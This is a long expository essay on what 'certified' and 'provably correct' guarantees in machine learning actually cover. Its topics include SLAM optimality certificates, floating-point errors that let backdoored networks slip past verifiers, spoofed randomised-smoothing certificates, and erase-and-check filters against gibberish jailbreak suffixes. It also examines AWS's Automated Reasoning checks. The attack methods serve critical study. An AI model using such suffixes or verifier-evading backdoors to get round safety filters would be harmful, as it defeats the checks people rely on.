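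A relaxation can sometimes prove that a robot's search has found the best estimate. Suppose the search finds an estimate with an error score of 12, where lower is better. The relaxed problem allows every possible estimate and some impossible ones, so its lowest score can't be above the true minimum. If its lowest score is also 12, no estimate can beat the robot's, and this proof is called a *certificate of optimality*. If its lowest score is 9, the robot's estimate may or may not be the best.

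*Certifiably Correct Range-Aided SLAM* (2023) explains that "certification" in robot perception usually refers to a certificate of this kind, so "certifiably correct" in its title means provably optimal. (SLAM is the task of building a map while tracking one's own position on it.) *One Ring to Rule Them All* (2020) calls optimality guarantees "of paramount importance" for safety-critical uses such as autonomous driving. But a passenger needs the car's estimate of where things are to be accurate, and the estimate that fits the data best may still be far from the truth.

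*TEASER* (2020), which presents an algorithm for aligning pairs of 3D scans, reports that some certified alignments were wrong by about 90 or 180 degrees because the scenes were symmetrical. In a scan of a hotel shower, the true alignment agreed with only 3 of the matched points, but the algorithm found one that was the wrong way round and agreed with 57. The certificates were still useful, since certified alignments were right more often than alignments in general, and the check rejected many bad ones.

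Carlone (2022), in *Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, sets out to find conditions under which the estimate is provably close to the truth. Carlone calls such conditions estimation contracts. The simplest applies to a method that looks for the estimate that agrees with as many measurements as possible. Suppose there are n measurements and d is the smallest number that can determine the answer. The contract requires that

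1. at least (n + d)/2 of the measurements are good, and
2. every set of d good measurements determines the answer.

Carlone illustrates this by fitting a plane to 15 points, 9 of which lie on the true plane. Three points determine a plane, so the first condition requires (15 + 3)/2 = 9 good points, which is exactly how many there are. The plane containing the most points must contain at least 9, because the true plane does. Two sets of 9 points out of 15 share at least 3, so this plane and the true plane have at least 3 of the points in common. If those 3 points determine a plane, the two planes are the same.

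In Carlone's example, however, 4 of the good points lie on a single line, so the second condition fails. A wrong plane contains those 4 points and the 6 outliers, for a total of 10, while the true plane contains 9. The wrong plane is therefore the optimal answer, and a certificate of its optimality would be valid.

Real measurements are noisy, so the general result limits the error and does not promise an exact answer:

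error ≤ 2c√k / σ

Here c is the largest error allowed in a good measurement, and k is the number of good measurements the estimate must fit. The quantity σ measures how tightly the least informative set of k selected measurements constrains the answer. If the good measurements nearly lie on a line, σ can be close to zero, and the bound then allows a huge error.

The first condition can easily fail outside the laboratory. If a large vehicle drives past a robot's camera, most of the points in the picture may belong to the vehicle. The best-supported estimate is then the robot's motion relative to the vehicle, not the ground. When more than half the measurements can be wrong in a consistent way, no method that returns a single answer is reliable. For such cases, Carlone adapts methods that return a short list of estimates, from which something else must choose, and gives conditions under which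 at least one estimate is close to the truth.

These contracts apply assume-guarantee reasoning to perception, and someone still has to show that the assumptions hold. That is hard, because a robot that could identify the good measurements would have no outlier problem. The simple contract also applies only when the robot has found the true optimum, which the relaxation doesn't always confirm. Carlone derives other contracts without this condition, but most of them concern relaxations that require too much computation to run. In Carlone's experiments, relaxations that require much less computation worked well, but without an equally general guarantee.

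*Certifiable 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2022) makes the same distinction with two certificates for neural networks that estimate an object's position. One shows that the network's output is among the solutions the input allows. The other, closer to a contract, shows that the input is good enough for such a solution to be right. As of 2026, even certificates of optimality are hard to use in practice. *Certifiable Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) says that the relaxations take a lot of computation to solve at full size, and that an approach requiring less computation sacrifices the guarantee.

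This is a specification gap, because researchers proved that an estimate was optimal when they wanted it to be right. It is hard to call this an overreading, since they published the failures and the missing conditions themselves. But a buyer of a "certifiably correct" perception system could easily misunderstand the phrase.

### When the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after almost every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of adding 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ with 64-bit numbers. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ first gives a final answer of 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while cancelling the two large numbers first gives 1. A neural network consists largely of long sums, and different processors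 and software libraries add them in different orders.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these small differences can make a verifier's conclusion false. They adjusted the brightness of test images until MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in principle, only just declared them robust. They then looked for nearby images that the network classified differently when it was run. They tested 64 images with five standard ways of running the network and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases, 66 of them from CIFAR-10. With one fast method of calculation, which makes larger rounding errors than the others, they found one in half of the cases.

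These images have less margin than a typical verified image would, so 82 out of 320 is not an estimate of how often verification fails in practice. CROWN, a relaxed verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline versions, because its loose bounds left a safety margin. However, when Jia and Rinard also chose the network's weights, they could make CROWN issue false certifications too.

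Jia and Rinard recommend that developers of sound verifiers state which ways of running a network their results cover. They reject the obvious remedy of proving robustness for a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has proved that this margin covers the rounding errors, and someone who designs the network can make those errors larger.

Verifiers make rounding errors too. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited this with networks that had a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its designer chose. According to Szász and colleagues, some verifiers missed the backdoor because of numerical errors in the optimisation software they rely on. Szász and colleagues tried one of these networks on several verifiers and got results from eight set-ups, three of which missed the backdoor because of a fault in the trusted base.

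Szász and colleagues' argument applies even to a verifier that makes no errors. They point out that verifiers prove properties of a function on real numbers, while the network in use is "a fundamentally different mathematical object". Its output depends on the number format and the order in which numbers are added, so if that order varies between runs, the same input can have several possible outputs.

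To show how much the two can differ, they gave an MNIST network backdoors that depend only on how the computer does its arithmetic. The table gives the accuracy of one of these networks, with the same weights and test images in each case.

| Software and hardware | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
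| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

All ten verifier set-ups the researchers tested detected this backdoor, since its effect was within the bounds the verifiers computed. None detected a backdoor that depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. This is the researchers' strongest result, because the network was actually 98.11% accurate in one format and 0.11% in the other. All the verifiers also missed a backdoor that only a few orders of addition would trigger, but it stayed inactive in all eight environments the researchers tried. That miss counts as a failure only if a sound verifier should cover every possible order, as the researchers believe.

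Two of the verifiers that failed, DeepZ and DeepPoly, take rounding into account, and Murray counts them as sound for a network's floating-point execution. This is consistent with the test results only if the soundness is limited to computers that use the number format and order of addition the verifier assumed. Szász and colleagues prove that a basic method of computing bounds is safe if it follows the same fixed order and rounding as the deployed network. They show that the method can fail if the order is unknown or varies, and they suspect that finding the worst possible order is NP-hard.

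All of these experiments needed either specially chosen images or a network designed to deceive, and none involved an attack on a product. Still, a person who downloads a network from a stranger and runs a verifier to decide whether to trust it is in exactly the position that Jia and Rinard describe. Developers who called their verifiers sound without specifying the arithmetic encouraged readers to interpret the claim slightly too broadly. Jia and Rinard say that earlier research rarely discussed the problem.

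### Repairing the arithmetic

Jia and Rinard suggest closing this gap by restricting the network's weights and intermediate results to multiples of fixed steps, chosen so that rounding to the nearest step removes any numerical error. The verifier's arithmetic then matches the computer's exactly. But researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks than about ordinary ones.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, using tools built for ordinary software. These tools can model floating-point arithmetic. The function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, should never fall as x rises, but Manino and colleagues show that it can in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Its value is 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

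Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew which answers to expect because they had designed or checked the programs. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and gave no answer on the rest. Nearly all the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool declared 10 unsafe programs safe. Manino and colleagues conclude that the tools are not ready for this work. The tools have improved over the years but still can't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

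Tobler and colleagues wrote a much simpler certifier and proved the program itself correct, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their certifier relies on a *Lipschitz constant* L, which limits how fast the margin can change. If the input moves by a distance ε, the margin changes by at most Lε, so the class can't change as long as

margin > Lε

If L is 4 and ε is 0.3, for example, the certifier accepts any image with a margin above 1.2. The method is quick because it computes L once for each pair of classes and then needs only a few operations per image. But L is a worst case over all inputs, so the method fails to certify some robust images.

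Tobler and colleagues had good reason to verify the certifier. An earlier one of this kind, by Leino and colleagues, had two bugs and a rounding problem. It reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a large distance of 1.58 for an MNIST network that Tobler and colleagues had doctored. They then found images that refuted 8,682 of its certificates. The earlier certifier also estimated L by a method that can give too low a value, which can lead it to certify images that are not robust.

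The verified certifier uses a method that never underestimates the true value, and it calculates with exact fractions. On honestly trained networks, its certified accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points lower than the unverified program's. Computing L for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. Tobler and colleagues point out that their proof still assumes the network itself runs in exact arithmetic.

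Murray, one of the three, later tested whether that assumption matters. L overstates how much the margin can change, but not always by enough to absorb the rounding errors. For each of three networks, Murray found 30 false certificates from the verified certifier, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the distances people normally use, a search of the certified test images found no false certificates for the honestly trained networks. This is good evidence that the certifier's reliability depends on the size of the rounding errors, which are tiny for these networks.

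Murray then altered the networks so that their rounding errors were about a million times larger, while their accuracy hardly changed. The verified certifier couldn't detect the change, because the networks were almost the same in exact arithmetic. It still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at the usual distance, and Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

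A larger L would not solve the problem, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's repair keeps L and adds a separate allowance E for rounding:

margin > Lε + E

E has to cover the image and every other image within distance ε of it. In the earlier example, an image with a margin of 1.25 passes the old check but fails the new one if E is 0.1. The new certifier also has to rule out numbers too large for the computer to store. It rejected every image whose certificate Murray had refuted, and it certified no images on the altered networks at the usual distances.

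The next table shows how much this lowers certified accuracy on honest networks. Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the two EMNIST sets extend MNIST to letters. For the last column, Murray reduced the allowance by measuring the actual rounding errors against a more precise run of the same network.

| Test set | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit numbers | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
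| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

Except on CIFAR-10, most of the losses in accuracy are small enough to be acceptable. Murray also found a way to compute L safely with ordinary 64-bit numbers, which cut the CIFAR-10 computation from 19 hours to about 20 seconds. For comparison, GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, had a certified accuracy of 0.02% or less on four of these five test sets in its 32-bit mode.

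Murray checked the theory with Rocq, a proof assistant, apart from some standard facts about matrices that the proofs assume. But a separate Python program issues the certificates, and nobody has verified it. Tobler and colleagues had a verified program, but its proof assumed the wrong arithmetic for the network, a mistake Murray's proof avoids. Murray's theory also assumes standard floating-point rules, which some processors and fast software routines don't follow. Specialised AI chips often use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and at 16 bits Murray's allowance for rounding is so large that the certifier issues no certificates.

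## Randomised smoothing and the word "certified", 2019 to 2026

The certifiers in the previous section use a network's weights, and most of them are too slow or too loose for large networks. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it can certify a classifier of any size. But it takes a lot of computation, and its guarantees hold with a stated probability rather than with certainty.

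Randomised smoothing is meant to protect against *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. In a well-known case, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after faint noise is added, though people still see a panda. Researchers have also made patches that cause a car's software to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Stronger attacks soon broke most proposed defences. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, hoped to escape this "cat-and-mouse game" with a proof. They found the exact guarantee for smoothing, which others had already proposed and proved weaker guarantees for.

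### Voting on noisy copies

The method starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new classifier g from it. To classify an image x:

1. Make many copies of x, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy.
2. Run f on each copy.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

Strictly speaking, g(x) is the class that would win with infinitely many copies. Let pA be the winner's share of the votes and pB the runner-up's. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

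R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The distance is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof works because moving the image a little also moves its cloud of noisy copies a little. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose votes fastest. With two classes, it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and after a move of distance t the winner's share is

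Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − t/σ)

In the example, the winner keeps at least 75% of the votes after a move of 0.3, and its share could fall to 50% only if the move reached 0.64. Any other base classifier with the same initial vote shares does at least as well.

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the certification program estimates them. It uses 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for pA. It then takes pB to be at most 1 − pA. If the lower limit isn't above 50%, the program abstains. The limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

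Cohen and colleagues tested this on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. They chose the best σ for each radius.

| Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

Certified accuracy again counts only images that are both certified and correctly classified. At the time, no other certified defence worked on images of this size.

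The certificate applies only to g. The base network f may be as fragile as ever, so a company that certified g and then deployed f to save time would have no guarantee. A program that runs g can use only a limited number of copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of images. The certificate covers which class g prefers, but doesn't ensure that the program will give an answer. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays within the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie and make the program abstain much more often.

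### How much a radius of 0.5 covers

Within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one colour value by half its range, or many values by much less. Other researchers measure attacks by the largest change to any single value, called the ℓ∞ distance. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give a rule for converting between such measures in *Position*, which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. For an image with d colour values, an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d.

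A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. A radius of 0.5 then allows every value to change by 0.5/√3072, which is about 0.009, or 2.3/255. The certificate therefore covers an attack that changes every value by two steps out of 255, but not by three. The target for some other defences is 8/255.

The problem is worse for larger images. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, and changing every value by one step produces an ℓ2 distance of 1.52. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't cover making the whole photograph one step brighter, a change nobody would notice.

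Cohen and colleagues also proved that if the vote shares are all we know about f, no calculation can certify a change larger than R. The classifier may well resist larger changes, but the vote shares aren't enough to prove it. Rotating or shifting a photograph usually changes many pixel values by a lot, so ℓ2 certificates are unlikely to cover those changes either.

This is a domain gap, and Cohen and colleagues disclosed it by stating both the measure and the radius in their abstract. Someone who repeats only "49% certified" leaves out most of what the number means.

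### Certificates on wrong answers

A wrong answer can carry a valid certificate, as the CIFAR-10 results in the previous section showed. If the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a cat picture "dog", the program with σ = 0.5 gives the same radius of 0.64 as it would if "dog" were correct.

Cullen and colleagues build their main argument on the fact that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest change of class. Researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which presumes that the image is clean and the classifier's answer is right. They can presume this because they know the true classes of their test images, but someone who runs a classifier on new photographs does not. A new photograph may already be an adversarial example, in which case the nearest change of class may be back to the right answer.

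In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same class 75% of the votes would be useless, but with σ = 0.5 it would still certify every image with a radius of 0.34.

People can also produce certified mistakes on purpose. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered photographs by more than the certified distance, but in ways that people hardly notice. The smoothed classifier then gave wrong answers with large certificates. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for the altered images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, the altered images had the larger average radius only at the lowest noise level, although Ghiasi and colleagues write that altered images had larger radii on average. At σ = 0.5, the averages were 0.38 for altered images and 0.61 for natural ones.

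They call these certificates "spoofed" but "still technically correct". Unlike the false certificates that Tobler and colleagues found, these don't come from bugs or rounding. The theorem still holds, so "breaking" in the title is a little strong. The attack misleads people who take a large radius as a sign that the label is right.

Certificates may help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an earlier paper by the same group as *Position*, describes an attack that uses certificates to find smaller alterations than comparable attacks, because a certificate shows which alterations are too small to work. Cullen and colleagues therefore advise developers to show certificates only to people they trust with access to the model.

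### The case for certifying anyway

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that it is. (ℓp is the general name for distances such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞.) Without a proof, people can judge a defence only by the attacks they have tried on it, and a better attack may later defeat it. A certificate covers every attack within its radius, including those nobody has invented yet, so it ends the cycle of broken defences for attacks of that size.

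Mangal and colleagues also set out what certified accuracy implies about a classifier as a whole, which they say researchers often leave unspecified. Suppose that images of different true classes are always at least 2ε apart, and that moving an image by up to ε never changes its true class. Then, whatever an attacker does within a distance ε,

accuracy under attack ≥ certified accuracy at ε

For the ImageNet classifier, this means no attack smaller than 0.5 can push accuracy below about 49% on photographs of the same kind. That figure is uncertain by about four percentage points either way because it comes from only 500 test images. The guarantee is still useful, because an undefended network has no such minimum.

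The same reasoning answers part of the objection about attacked images. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the altered image gets a certificate with a radius of 0.6. The original image is then inside that radius, so the classifier gives both images the same class and the attack has failed. If the radius is only 0.3, the original may be outside it, so the certificate can't rule out that the attack changed the class.

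A certificate is useful to anyone who knows the limit on how much an attacker can change the input. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but they go too far in concluding that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable information these methods currently provide. People outside a laboratory rarely know the limit, however, and the attack by Ghiasi and colleagues succeeds by exceeding it.

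Real attackers aren't limited to small changes, but Mangal and colleagues regard resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement, because a classifier that changes its answer when nobody can see a difference isn't fit for security-critical work, whatever else it can withstand. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "looks the same to a person", so researchers need a substitute. They could train a second network to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues also cite evidence that training for robustness to small changes improves resistance to other changes, and that more accurate vision networks allow stronger safety proofs for the systems that contain them.

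Mangal and colleagues acknowledge weak points in their case. Classifiers are usually parts of larger systems, and they call it a "relatively unexplored question" whether a robust classifier makes the system safe. They also note that few people use certified defences in practice.

Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is still protection, but think that calling it a guarantee is likely to produce "security theater", the appearance of security without much substance. A company that believes its model is certified against adversarial examples may see no need for other defences. They also think researchers should explain the limits whenever they present a certificate. One objection is that the methods are still meant for specialists, who can read the stated limits, but Cullen and colleagues reply that non-specialists in companies that rely on AI may also come across the results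 and overestimate them.

This worry about readers is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and Cullen and colleagues support it with an analogy to privacy technology rather than a case in which someone relied on a certificate and came to harm. Cohen and colleagues had stated the object, measure, radius and confidence of their guarantee. By the test in the first section, the limits of smoothing are therefore mostly gaps that nobody is known to have misread, and the best-documented overreading was by the researchers themselves.

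### An average that hides the hard images

Researchers often compare ways of training a network for smoothing by their *average certified radius*, which is the mean radius over all test images, with wrong answers counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can score well on this measure by doing extremely well on easy images, even if it fails on hard ones.

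The radius grows very quickly as a vote approaches unanimity, so raising the correct class's share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% on one image adds about as much to the average radius as raising it from 0 to 76% on another. Sun and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is wrong on half of the images. The other gets 90% of the votes right on every image. With 200 noisy copies per image, the useless classifier has a higher average radius than the good one, 0.913 compared with 0.909, and it stays ahead with more copies.

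Real training methods had the same fault. Those with the best averages did worse on hard images than ordinary training with noisy images. Sun and colleagues then deliberately neglected the hard images, for instance by discarding them during training, and achieved the highest average yet on CIFAR-10. They also reviewed papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Of the ten that adapted the network and claimed the best results so far, seven based the claim on the average alone. The individual certificates were valid, but researchers had taken a higher average to mean that a classifier was more robust overall.

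### Cheaper certificates with average guarantees

The 0.1% chance of error in Cohen and colleagues' method applies to each image separately, however rare or difficult. The program therefore has to start from scratch for every image, and it took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, far too slow for a car. Two methods from 2026 avoid most of this work by giving a guarantee that holds on average across images.

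In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the winner's vote share from a single run on the image. They compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of calibration images and choose a deduction large enough to cover nearly all the overestimates. If the network predicts 90% and the deduction is 5 percentage points, the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.85), or 0.52. In their tests, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the sampling method's, and one network run replaced up to 10,000.

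Park and colleagues proved that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the radius for a new image from the same source as the calibration images is not too large. They call these radii "provably conservative", which a reader could take to mean that each one is safe. However, the remaining 5% is a share of all images. If only half get a certificate, all the errors could fall in that half, and one certificate in ten could be wrong.

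Attacked images pose a more serious difficulty because they don't come from the same source as the calibration images. The certificate again applies only to g, guaranteeing that g keeps its answer near a clean image. But the user receives the second network's answer, and the theorem does not cover what that network does with an altered image.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explicitly account for attacked images in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* They run the full certificate on a few hundred calibration images and use the results to set a threshold for a test that needs much less computation, which checks the network's confidence on one noisy copy of an image. They choose the threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of future images are *false approvals*, in which an attacker has changed the network's answer and it still passes the test. The original image must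 come from the usual source, but the attacker may then alter it in any way within the radius.

The table shows their results for a standard network on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. The full method ran the network 2,000 times per image. The faster method ran it 51 times, 50 of them to choose the class.

| Radius | Certified accuracy, full method | Certified accuracy, cheap test | Images approved by the cheap test only |
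|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08% | 48.53% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 53.61% | 41.70% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 47.62% | 28.04% | 0.26% |

The saving is large and the error rates are low, at least for small radii. But the 5% limit is easy to misread because it is a share of all images, not just the approved ones. At a radius of 0.5 the faster test approves only 29% of images, so the guarantee would allow about one approval in six to be false, although the measured rate was below one in a hundred.

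The limit also doesn't hold for each kind of image separately. If 2% of a car's images show cyclists, the test could wrongly approve every attacked image of a cyclist and still keep the overall error rate under 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can exceed the limit in rare classes. They also assume that attackers don't control which images arrive. Someone who found a photograph that usually gets through could submit it repeatedly, and the limit on the average error rate would no longer apply to the images the system receives.

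Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for jobs that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate, but they still call the result a certificate. One of their tables lists certified accuracy of 48.53% for this low-compute test and 41.2% for a method that guarantees every certificate individually, with a note that the guarantees differ. A reader who copies the two numbers without the note will probably assume the larger one means better protection.

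## Certified filters and logic checks around language models, 2023 to 2026

Randomised smoothing certifies classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, but a chatbot can write almost anything. Nobody can yet write a formula for "harmful" or "untrue" and prove that a chatbot's answers will be neither. From 2023, researchers and companies instead proved properties of the safeguards around a model, such as filters on its prompts, checks on its answers and limits on what it can do with tools like email.

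### Erasing the end of a prompt

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 researchers showed that a program could find near-gibberish strings that often made a chatbot comply when added to the end of such a request. Filters that screen prompts have the same weakness. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained a small filter that caught all 120 harmful prompts in their test set. An attack that added 12 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) reduced its detection rate to zero.

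Their remedy, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then again without the last token, without the last two, and so on until it has removed d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure rejects the prompt. Let F(P) be 1 if the filter alone flags prompt P and 0 if it doesn't, and let E be the same for the whole procedure. For every suffix α of at most d tokens,

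E(P + α) ≥ F(P)

The proof takes one line. If the attacker added seven tokens, the version with those seven tokens removed is the original prompt, which the filter flags. The published theorem averages both sides, so it also covers filters that sometimes change their answer to the same prompt.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's ordinary detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, so Kumar and colleagues could measure it without running any attacks. It was 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with their own small filter. A filter that flagged every prompt would also get 100%, so the rate means little without the share of harmless prompts that get through. With up to 20 tokens erased, that share was about 97% for Llama 2 and 98% for the small filter, but these figures are measured, with no proof that guarantees them.

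The theorem covers only additions to a prompt. Someone who rewords a request or disguises it as a scene in a novel has written a new prompt, which the filter may miss. The test prompts were blunt, such as a request for a video tutorial on committing fraud. A version of the method covers tokens that an attacker scatters through a prompt, but checking for up to six of them took 28 seconds per prompt, even with the small filter. The theorem also doesn't cover the chatbot's reply to a prompt that passes the filter.

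Kumar and colleagues wrote that their methods can ensure that language models "do not produce harmful content", which is more than they proved. This is a mild overreading, and they corrected it in the next paragraph by warning that the Llama 2 version fails on 8% of harmful prompts and that their methods depend entirely on the filter.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a safeguard that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. It works like this:

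1. Language models translate the policy document into logical rules. One might be that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service qualify for parental leave.
2. An employee writes that they work full time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot answers that they qualify. Language models translate this exchange into premises (full-time, 18 months) and a claim (eligible).
3. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, compares the claim with the rules and premises. It returns "valid" if the claim must be true, "invalid" if it must be false, and "satisfiable" if it could be either.

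The solver can find possibilities that language models miss. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the AWS team's own paper by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example in which a pensioner with $35.40 asks to visit a park and a chatbot answers that this isn't enough. The visit costs $35.75 at the normal senior rate, but visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credits reduces the senior discount but still lowers the total to $35.34, which the pensioner can afford. The solver found this option, while two Claude models asked to judge the chatbot's answer approved it.

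Only the third step has a guarantee. If the employee had written 18 weeks and the translation recorded 18 months, the solver's proof that 18 months qualifies for leave would be correct but wouldn't apply to that employee. According to the AWS user guide page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the translation "may contain errors", while the solver's step is "mathematically sound". According to another page, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks don't protect against malicious instructions hidden in the text or detect off-topic answers, and they work only in English. They also report findings without blocking anything, so the customer's own software has to act on them. A "valid" result covers only what the policy has variables for. In the guide's example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note",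 and the checks might approve this if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

AWS's announcements are much less careful. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate, from tools that are "not guessing or predicting accuracy". Experts interviewed at the time for ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* doubted that the checks would stop every invented fact. At the full launch, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The longer launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), added "provable assurance" but didn't explain what the 99% measures. AWS was still using the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails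 adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

### What the 99% measures

The closest published figure is in An and colleagues' paper. They tested the checks three times on each of 563 questions and answers about policy documents, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

| | Checks returned "valid" | Checks returned something else |
|---|---|---|
| Answer really was valid | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not valid | 10 | 548 |

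An and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%, which they define as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals (10 of 1,689 were). In logic, a sound method makes no wrong approvals. By the paper's definition, a program that never approved anything would score 100%, and they acknowledge that their measure rewards abstaining. The checks recognised 14.9% of the valid answers. Their accuracy, the share of all answers correctly classified as valid or not valid, was 42.4%.

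For someone reading an approved answer, the most useful figure is the share of approved answers that were right. In AWS's own test, that was 169 out of 179, or 94.4%. An unsigned page on sysdesign-wiki calls the 99% figure "a provable lower bound for any output that passes", provided that the policy is correct and the solver finishes. This claims too much, since nobody proved the 99% figure and AWS's result was lower.

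An and colleagues defend their choice of measure by saying that their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. When the checks withhold approval, the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the customer to a person, so An and colleagues regard unrecognised valid answers as deferrals rather than failures. This is a fair argument for an operator with staff to take the deferred cases. It doesn't justify announcing "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", because most readers will take that to mean the checks recognise nearly all correct answers.

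Revision helps with the deferrals. On real company policies, three rounds raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But those approvals came from the checks themselves, and each new attempt gives a mistranslation another chance to pass. In a separate test with up to ten rounds, a panel of three language-model judgments disagreed with roughly four in ten of the final approvals. The panel had also failed to accept two thirds of the valid answers in the main test, so it's unclear how many of the disputed approvals were wrong.

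Errors can also come from the policy rules, which no person had reviewed in the main test. An and colleagues studied this with an airline's refund policy. Under the policy, passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, but the document lists exceptions elsewhere, such as being denied boarding. The translation had turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions, which clashed with the rule about denied boarding, so the checks rejected a correct answer as impossible. After several hours of human review, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 in 62 tests, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of a possible 44. However, the reviewers had used some of these tests while making their corrections, and only about a third were held back. Since February 2026, users have been able to trace each rule to the original text, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include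 references to the source document* (2026). This should make such reviews easier.

### A perfect solver behind an imperfect translator

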